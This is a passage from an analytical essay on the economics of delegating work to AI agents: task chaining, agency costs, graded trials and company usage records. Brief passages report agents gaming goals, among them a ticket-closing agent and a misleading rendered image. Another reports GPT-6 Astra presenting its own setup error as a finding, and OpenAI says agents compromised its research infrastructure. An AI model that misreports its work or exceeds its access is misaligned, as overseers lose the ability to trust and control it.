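Their worked example has three steps. The first takes a person 25 units of time either to do or to check on its own, and the AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 units to do, and the AI gets it right 30% of the time. The third takes a person 8 units to do or 4 to check, and the AI gets it right 90% of the time. A company that considers each step separately gives the first two to a person and the third to the AI, which takes 35.4 units in total. Chaining all three, so that the AI does them in a row and a person checks only the final result, takes 15.6. The chain takes less time even though it includes a step the AI usually gets wrong, because a person who took over that step would have to check the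 AI's work on the one before it.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the person checking the final output always recognises a failure. The chain in the example succeeds on only about 26% of attempts, so if a worker caught 90% of the failures, as in the cost model, more than a fifth of the results they accepted would still be bad. Demirer and colleagues also assume that failures are independent and that another attempt may always succeed. METR's tests suggest otherwise for some work, since GPT-5 failed certain tasks on every run.

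The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the plan that needs the least human time uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two easy steps are side by side, the company can chain them and check once, which reduces the total to about 24. The model and the steps are the same in both cases, so a company with the alternating workflow might conclude that agents are not good enough when the problem is partly the order of its steps.

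To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined data on which work tasks people use AI for with data on the order of those tasks. AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce, and it was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring steps. When the steps suited to AI were scattered through a workflow, AI did fewer of them. A language model generated the task order for occupations, but the pattern also held in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These correlations fit the theory but do not show that companies arranged their work this way for the reason the theory gives.

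### Delegation to an agent nobody watches

Long before AI, economists asked how an owner can rely on a manager whose work the owner cannot see. In 1976, Jensen and Meckling answered that delegation always involves what they called agency costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the three components of these costs to AI: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the residual loss from decisions the principal would not have made. In the cost model, r represents monitoring, and most of the residual loss comes from failures that review misses.

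The classical remedy is a payment schedule that makes hard work in the agent's interest too, as in Bengt Holmström's 1979 model, where the principal sees the outcome but not the effort. This does not carry over directly to software. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) treats the AI as something that executes a specification, with no separate interests and no choice of how hard to try. A bonus cannot motivate such a system. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues more broadly that the economic theory and the law of agency developed around humans, and that their usual ways of controlling an agent may work poorly on AI.

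The problem remains even when the agent has no self-interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customer tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. The instructions didn't mention satisfying the customer because an employee would have known to do so. Agents also act on information the principal never sees, such as a supplier's web page that a purchasing manager would have dismissed as advertising. Both kinds of failure can produce output that looks finished, which makes d lower than a reviewer might expect.

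The problem of hidden effort can return with the firm that sells the agent's services. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers a customer who sees the final output but not which model produced it or how much computing went into it. The seller can save money by using a cheaper model. The paper works out a contract that ties payment to results and finds the point at which the seller would switch models. Incentives can again influence behavior here, because the seller does have interests. But the contract works only if the customer can tell a good result from a bad one, so the difficulty of checking remains.

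The other classical option is to monitor the work instead of paying for the result. Unger and Narayanan note that agents generally do not reveal their intermediate steps, and that the steps may be hard to follow even when they do. They want "white-box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work, so that a reviewer could check a doubtful assumption without redoing the whole task. They think companies have put too little work into such agents. Developers would need records of how work gets done to train them, and these are plentiful for software but scarce for law or medicine. The agents that are easiest to review may therefore keep appearing first in software, where review was already easiest.

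### Reorganisation and the electric factory

The cost model treats the task as fixed, but a company can change it. It can rearrange steps so that one check covers several, make mistakes reversible to reduce L, or write down what the agent needs to know. These changes cost money up front. At a saving of $80 a task, an $80,000 reorganisation pays for itself only after 1,000 tasks. On this explanation, companies lag because the gains come from reorganising work, which is slow.

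The standard historical case is factory electrification, which Pethokoukis (2023) applied to AI in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) tells the history in detail in *From Shafts to Wires*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. At first, manufacturers just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.

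Factories later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and finally put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. This let them place machines in the order of production and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. Energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so saving it mattered little. Manufacturers estimated that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times the power.

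Factories took decades to make this change. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 article made the comparison with computers famous, blamed the delay largely on old factories that still worked and so were not worth replacing to suit a new source of power. David (1990) pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's first power station as his own readers were from the first microprocessors.

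The comparison with electrification seems to fit AI agents poorly. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the total motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. It also worked best in new buildings. A company can use an agent over its existing network, without a new building, and can start with one task next week. If existing equipment was the main obstacle to electrification, agents should spread much faster than electrification did.

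Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, tested which features of the transition to electric power made it slow. In their model, new plants start with the latest technology and get better at using it. Data on American factories implied that this learning lasted at least 20 years. The transition is slow only if businesses have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology, because a well-practised old plant can outperform a new one for a long time. Plants with little such knowledge switch first. This explains why manufacturers kept investing in steam for decades after electric power became available.

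Atkeson and Kehoe's result supports only a weaker version of the analogy when applied to offices. They calculated that computers would spread as slowly as electricity only if more than half the workforce had been in organisations whose business practices were over 60 years old. Few companies work as they did 60 years ago, so built-up knowledge alone is unlikely to make a transition as slow as electrification. Their figure concerned earlier information technology, though, and cannot be used to predict when AI agents will spread.

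Will Rinehart, a colleague of Pethokoukis at AEI, turned their work into questions for a Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026). One question was whether companies can add AI to existing processes or must redesign them, as they did for electricity. The economics of chains suggests that they can do both, with different returns. An agent that drafts one document for review fits into the existing process, like the motor in the Taftville basement. Handing over consecutive steps saves more, but a company may have to move steps between people and decide where the checks go.

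Dwarkesh Patel rejects the view that organisation is the obstacle. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he called slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI with a person's abilities would be easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could start more copies once one had proved itself. If companies are not doing this, the models must lack something. He thought they lacked the ability to learn on the job, since every workplace depends on skills and context that no developer can train in beforehand.

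His argument is strong against the claim that agents can already do everything an employee can and only habit keeps companies from using them, but it is weaker as a general rule. A new employee joins a system built for employees, with managers who know how to supervise people and handle their mistakes. If agents cannot pick up a company's unwritten rules, somebody has to write the rules down, so the agents' lack of ability forces the company to reorganise. Better learning would reduce that work, but so would better documentation, which a company can start on now.

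*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) offers more direct evidence, from an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received advanced models, credits to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised production around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The group that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times the revenue. Its demand for labour did not change.

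Both groups had the same models, so the difference must come from what the firms knew about using them. That supports the organisational explanation over the idea that model ability alone determines how much companies gain. The revenue figure warrants caution because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms and the programme lasted only ten weeks. Firms may also find more uses for AI without delegating more work to it.

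*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared startups built around AI from the start with other startups of the same industry and age. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, with about 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers, according to the abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), yet investors valued them about as highly. Much of the difference came from building AI into the product, which a bank or an insurer with an established product cannot easily copy. Firms were not randomly assigned to be AI-native, and investors' enthusiasm for AI may have raised the valuations. Neither study included large established companies, whose employees would have to give up old routines as well as find new ones.

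## Graded trials of realistic work

The startup experiments measured what firms gained from AI, not how good its work was. A company deciding whether to delegate a job also needs to know how often the people who do it now would accept an agent's work. Several research groups have given models realistic work and asked people to grade the results. The share that passes ranges from zero to about 70%, depending largely on how much the graders demand.

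### Answers a manager would accept without edits

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the largest of these trials. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They collected 12,078 worked examples of 6,648 tasks and had five language models, from a pool of 41, attempt each example. People with experience of the job confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and graded each response from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

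Across all models, including old and small ones, 60% of responses earned at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. The best models available in mid-2024 produced usable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%. The share of usable work ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the trial covered only tasks that involve text.

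The study first attracted attention in April 2026 through a preliminary version with fewer than a third as many evaluations. Fortune reported from that version that models had reached the "minimally sufficient" grade on roughly 65% of tasks by late 2025, while their chance of a top grade never exceeded 50% at any task length. The grades don't support the magazine's conclusion that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job calls for several steps, creativity or precision. The top grade, a 9, means better than an average worker, and many competent employees would miss it too. In the July figures, about five-sixths of the usable responses were at least as good as an average worker's.

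Somebody would have had to edit or redo about 30% of the best models' responses, and that number matters more for delegation. In the cost model's example, a 70% success rate with review is comfortably enough when an uncaught failure costs $10,000, but too low when it costs $50,000.

The trial also left out much of what delegation involves. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model answered once, in no more than 700 words. It did not have to open files, find out what a customer meant or work with anyone else. The graders judged only the text, not the results of relying on it, so a persuasive mistake counted as a success if the grader missed it. Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, which favours the models.

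However, the newest models in the trial date from 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at the same pace, models will produce usable work on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. They describe this as an upper bound because the supply of computing power may not keep growing as fast. Even 97% would be barely high enough for a company in the $50,000 example to stop reviewing the work.

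### Projects a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole commissions instead of short texts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, developed it with Scale Labs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include floor plans, product designs, animated advertisements, audio editing, data analysis and web applications. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional made. The main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

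The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced in 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the increase may come from better equipment. The newer agents worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. A poor setup is therefore unlikely to have held these agents back.

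An agent with a 15.8% success rate would rarely save a client money. The average project is worth $600, so a client who tried the agent first and hired a freelancer after each failure would save about $95 in freelance fees per attempt. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, and an agent that spent all of it would cost more than it saved, even if checking its work were free. This calculation assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. A client who knew which projects suited the agent could do much better.

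Checking the work took effort, though. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on that model. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted it, but they would have found the problem if they had opened the 3D file.

The Center also tried to automate the grading with an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. It adjusted the judge until its results matched human grades for four earlier agents. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work the judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human evaluators passed 8.33%. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right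 order.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's leniency to its inability to operate professional software competently, which the agents it grades also lack the skill to do. This is the shared blind spot that Catalini and colleagues warned about. The critic agent still improved the drafts. A company could likewise use an AI reviewer to improve work before a person sees it, and still be wrong to let that reviewer give the final approval.

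### Shorter tasks are not always safer

Both trials' results differ from METR's on how much task length matters. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to their grades, as METR does to its test results, and repeated the calculation on METR's original data. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, the MIT curve predicts about 53% success on tasks ten times as long, while the curve for METR's data predicts about 34%. The MIT data showed no statistically significant decline in success on longer tasks in roughly half of the occupational groups, including legal work.

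On the Remote Labor Index, success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In minutes, agents finished some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The index is weaker evidence than the MIT data about how project length affects success, because agents failed most projects of every length, which makes any decline hard to see.

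On so flat a curve, the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. With the MIT slope, the ratio would be more than 100,000, far beyond the range of tasks tested. The best models' 80% horizon on the MIT tasks never exceeded about five minutes. A software company can make an agent more reliable by giving it smaller pieces of work. For much other office work, smaller pieces would help little, and the company would do better to find out which kinds of task the agent does well.

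A flat curve can also make modest progress produce a large increase in the time horizon. In the MIT data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, while the share of usable responses rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer the latter measure for this reason. After a year, a manager would notice eight to ten fewer responses in every hundred that need fixing. A record horizon could therefore leave a company's decision unchanged, although METR's curve is steep enough to make the horizon more meaningful for software work.

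The reason the curves differ is uncertain. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made little difference. The workers' estimates of task length are surely inaccurate, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is the work itself, since METR's tasks mostly have one right answer and theirs often do not. The design of their trial may also contribute. Many jobs take a long time because someone has to gather information and keep track of it, and the trial's prompts removed that work by supplying everything needed.

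MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) presents the result as evidence that sudden surges in ability, like those METR found, are the exception across the economy. The data support that claim for text that a model can write from a complete brief, but they provide much less evidence about agents that must work through a company's systems for days.

### The standard for an employee

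Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. It began in February 2026 with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to get the best available agents to do his regular tasks and described the results in *How close is AI to taking my job?* The agents failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

By October the trial had grown to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision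 if an employee had handed it in.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a reviewer would have had to examine the setup to discover the mistake. Fable 5.1's characteristic failure was much easier to see. After studying many examples of Epoch's style, it made a chart too crowded to communicate anything.

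Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so a company comparing only benchmark scores would have missed the difference. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

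"None" makes agents sound less capable than they are, because Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The results therefore don't measure what share of Epoch's work agents can do. Eleven tasks from one research group are also a narrow sample of office work, and many employers have lower standards for charts.

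Epoch now partly automates the charting task in its daily work, even though the agent succeeds only most of the time. Staff can spot a bad chart at a glance, so the remaining failures do little harm. Epoch started using the agent as soon as it was good enough, with no sign that a general distrust of AI or a need to reorganise delayed the decision. But Epoch's staff know these models unusually well, and a bank might take longer to find out that the agent had improved.

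In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, agents also meet many of a job's requirements without completing the job. Its 91 tasks are part of simulated weeks-long projects, and the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but met all of them on 3% of tasks.

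Part of the reason is that the probabilities of meeting each criterion multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring theory. An agent that met each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all 20 on only about 12% of attempts. Whether a company should care depends on which criteria the agent misses. A report with one badly formatted table is nearly finished, but one invented figure may make it worse than no report.

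### Code that passes its tests

METR has compared the results of automatic software tests with the judgment of people who would have to maintain the code. In 2025 it gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to add to the project as it stood, because it lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was poorly written.

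In 2026 METR repeated the comparison with agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' repairs that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. That estimate accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected some human-written repairs that the projects had adopted.

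A rejection in these studies does not mean that the agent could not have done the work. Human developers normally fix and resubmit code that comes back with comments, but the agents had no chance to do so. Epoch's employee standard has the same limitation, since managers routinely send back drafts by good employees. An agent that needs one round of comments may still save time, as long as the reviewer can see what is wrong.

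The table compares an easier and a harder standard within each trial, where the work being judged is the same or nearly so.

| Trial | Easier standard | Harder standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 60% usable without edits | 27% better than an average worker's |
| Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 | 17.9% accepted by an AI judge | 6.25% accepted by people |
| Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% of rubric items met | No task up to the employee standard |
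| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% passed automatic tests | None ready to use as it stood |

Scores fall in every row, and the two lowest results come from trials where reviewers applied the standards of their own workplace or of an established software project. The gap between these columns may explain much of why employers remain cautious despite the benchmark record. If so, the claim in the title of Pethokoukis's essay that "AI can do the work" holds for drafts but not for much finished work.

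The low scores may still understate how well agents would do ordinary jobs. People who design benchmarks want tasks that models cannot yet do, because a test that every model passes can't show which is better. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* reports that the makers of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, used language models to make some of the tasks harder. Nobody knows how much less realistic this made them. An employer deciding what to delegate would start with the routine work that such benchmarks leave out. The MIT trial comes closer to testing that work, which may be one reason its scores are so much higher.

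### Whether help from AI saves time

All of these trials grade the finished work. A company also wants to know whether people get more done with AI after counting the time they spend writing instructions and correcting mistakes. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

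The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They supervised the AI closely, so the trial measured assisted work rather than delegation. It shows that experienced people can be wrong by a wide margin about how much time a tool saves them, which is a reason for caution about any survey that relies on their estimates.

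METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster, and that interval also included no effect. The tools had improved a great deal between the trials, which is the most natural explanation for the change.

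But METR did not trust the new figures and thought the real benefit was probably larger. A growing number of developers refused to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so leaving them out would make it look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. It decided to redesign the experiment because too few developers would still agree to do some of their tasks without AI.

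## Records from AI companies: how much work agents are given and finish

METR struggled to find developers who would work without AI, but AI companies can study agents without asking anyone to stop using them. Their staff use agents every day, and the software records each session. OpenAI published two reports on such records in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has published figures on its staff and customers. These records describe real work instead of test tasks. However, the companies choose which figures to release, and they profit when other companies delegate more work to agents.

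### OpenAI's success rates

For its report of 6 September, OpenAI had an AI classifier review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence that the agent had succeeded or failed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

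Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people on the tasks, and its success rates apply only to work whose outcome the classifier could determine. The second point is a serious limitation for anyone interested in delegation, because an agent's mistakes do the most harm where they are hard to see, and a task with a hidden mistake is likely to be left out or counted as a success.

In the November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The September report had also counted successes that involved human help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

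Stepping in can still be worthwhile, since ten minutes of redirection is little time to spend for a day's work. But somebody has to notice that the agent needs redirecting, so the work is supervised rather than fully delegated. In another September announcement, OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but an agent can fit that description and still fail at most of those tasks.

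The kind of work mattered more than its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the company's November report, which appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
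| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The bottom two rows are mostly programming, the field in which agents set their benchmark records. Even at OpenAI, though, agents that did well on programming tests were not ready for all of the company's programming. Code that runs models for users presumably has to fit into a large system that many other people are changing, whereas a benchmark task comes with everything the agent needs.

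Researchers also found agents weak at research judgment, planning experiments and writing good software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents needed close supervision because work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct. These researchers know the models as well as anyone does, and they still had trouble telling when an agent had gone wrong. More experience with AI is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of checking agents' work at other companies.

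Most staff credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but was not at all sure this would last.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of computing a day on agents in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Researchers at the 90th percentile used about $7,000 a day in August, $11,000 in September and $23,000 in October.

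These are the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own computing costs. An outside company would have to pay these prices to use agents as heavily as the median researcher does. At the $100 an hour assumed in the cost model, $2,400 would pay three employees for a day. Some companies may use agents less than OpenAI does because they do not get them at cost.

The gap between typical and heavy users is hard to attribute to the models' ability, because everyone was at the same company. Fortune (2026) reported that in September a few OpenAI researchers were comfortable running many agents, while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly". By mid-October, more than two-thirds were running at least four at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Differences in their jobs must account for some of the gap, but people also seem to need time to learn how to manage several agents. The change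 within weeks suggests that hesitation can fade quickly when colleagues already use the tools and somebody else pays. But the agents were also improving over those months, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from learning.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, and developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when they had taken longer with it. The answers are therefore better evidence of how much researchers like the agents than of how much work the agents do.

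OpenAI has also restricted agents for security reasons unrelated to whether they finish their tasks. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August, it moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

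### Why 46% and 16 hours are hard to compare

Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, while OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's own models, so comparing OpenAI's 46% with Mythos Preview's 16 hours doesn't show that agents lose most of their ability outside a test. The two sources may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for an experienced OpenAI researcher, a three-hour task in its records could take one of METR's contractors much longer.

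The tasks are also messier. Lee points out that workplace goals can change mid-task, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. A researcher might ask for a chart, see it and realise that a different experiment would be more useful. The classifier could reasonably count that session as a failure even if the agent did exactly what the researcher asked. METR's test tasks exclude such cases.

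OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as agents improved. Suppose a team gives agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, and the agents succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second, for an overall rate of 52%. If the team switches to three monitoring tasks for every inference-code task, the overall rate rises to 65.5% although the agents are no better. If researchers instead gave harder work to better agents, the records would understate the improvement. OpenAI saw its staff delegate longer and higher-level tasks over the year, which makes understatement somewhat more likely.

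### Naam's comparison

Naam tries to make the comparison fairer by estimating how the companies' own models would do on METR's tasks. His calculation has three parts:

1. He starts from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and converts it into an estimated METR time horizon at 80% success.
2. From the company's internal data, he estimates the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time.
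3. He divides the benchmark estimate by the internal one.

The result is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The benchmark estimate for the best models as of 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The table shows a rough check, made by fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks. The fit treats each band as a single task length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

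| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Sixteen minutes is close enough to Naam's figure of 12 to make it plausible. The 80% horizon also hardly changed while the 50% horizon more than doubled, which fits his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. But both 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks at least seven times as long.

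The success rates behind the 33-fold gap differ by much less than the horizons do. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, the benchmark horizon is about six and a half hours, so the benchmarks would predict 80% success on tasks of that length. OpenAI recorded 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That shortfall is still large enough to matter to a company deciding what to delegate. In the cost model's $10,000 example, delegating with review saves money only if the success rate is above 47%, so a manager who relied on the benchmark estimate would delegate and lose money.

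One of the three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into hours adds error, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable. But even if the benchmark estimates were three times too high, OpenAI's ratio would still be 11.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam could make little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released comparable detail, which he calls irresponsible. If Anthropic is far ahead, his result would apply less widely, but that would not explain the gap at OpenAI and Google, since the ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's results with a benchmark estimate for its own models.

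The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information given, and an agent's failure at these is weak evidence about its ability. If one task in five were impossible, the same calculation would raise the October 80% horizon for the remaining tasks from 16 minutes to 44. That would close a good part of the gap, but far from all of it. The adjustment would also matter little to an employer, because its staff will make impossible requests too.

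Naam attributes the gap mainly to how clear-cut benchmark tasks are. His measure probably also contributes, because comparing hours exaggerates modest differences in success rates, as it did in the MIT trial. A company would learn more from OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, because it doesn't need to limit agents to 12-minute tasks if it can assign them the monitoring work and keep the inference code for its own staff.

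### Google's account of its own work

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, it assessed how far it had automated its own AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that this assessment is new. Google concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was automating some components of its research and development, with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the work from end to end. This is consistent with Naam's view that agents are much less independent at work than on benchmarks, but it does not confirm a horizon of 9 minutes.

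Google gives agents some very large jobs. According to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon agents are helping to translate Google's older code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. One project, the core of the Fuchsia operating system, has more than 800,000 lines. Google audits all of this code automatically and manually, tests it in simulated systems and verifies it further before putting it into production.

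Translated code is easier to check than most office work because the old program shows what the new one should do. Google can run both and compare the results. It still has people audit the code, although it built the agent and would benefit from showing that human audits are unnecessary.

### How long users let Claude Code work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by McCain, Millar and colleagues, uses data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to study how much independence people give an agent. It measures the length of turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026.

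The increase was smooth. McCain and colleagues would have expected a jump with each model release if better models alone had caused it, so they suggest that heavy users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved. This inference is reasonable but weak. Even an increase caused entirely by better models could look gradual, because they plotted a seven-day average and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

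After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with narrower work tasks. If changes in who uses the tool can shorten the longest turns, they may also have helped lengthen them earlier.

Comparing new and experienced users gives better evidence of growing trust. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. McCain and colleagues conclude that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

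Some of this difference may have existed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it more than others did even in their first week.

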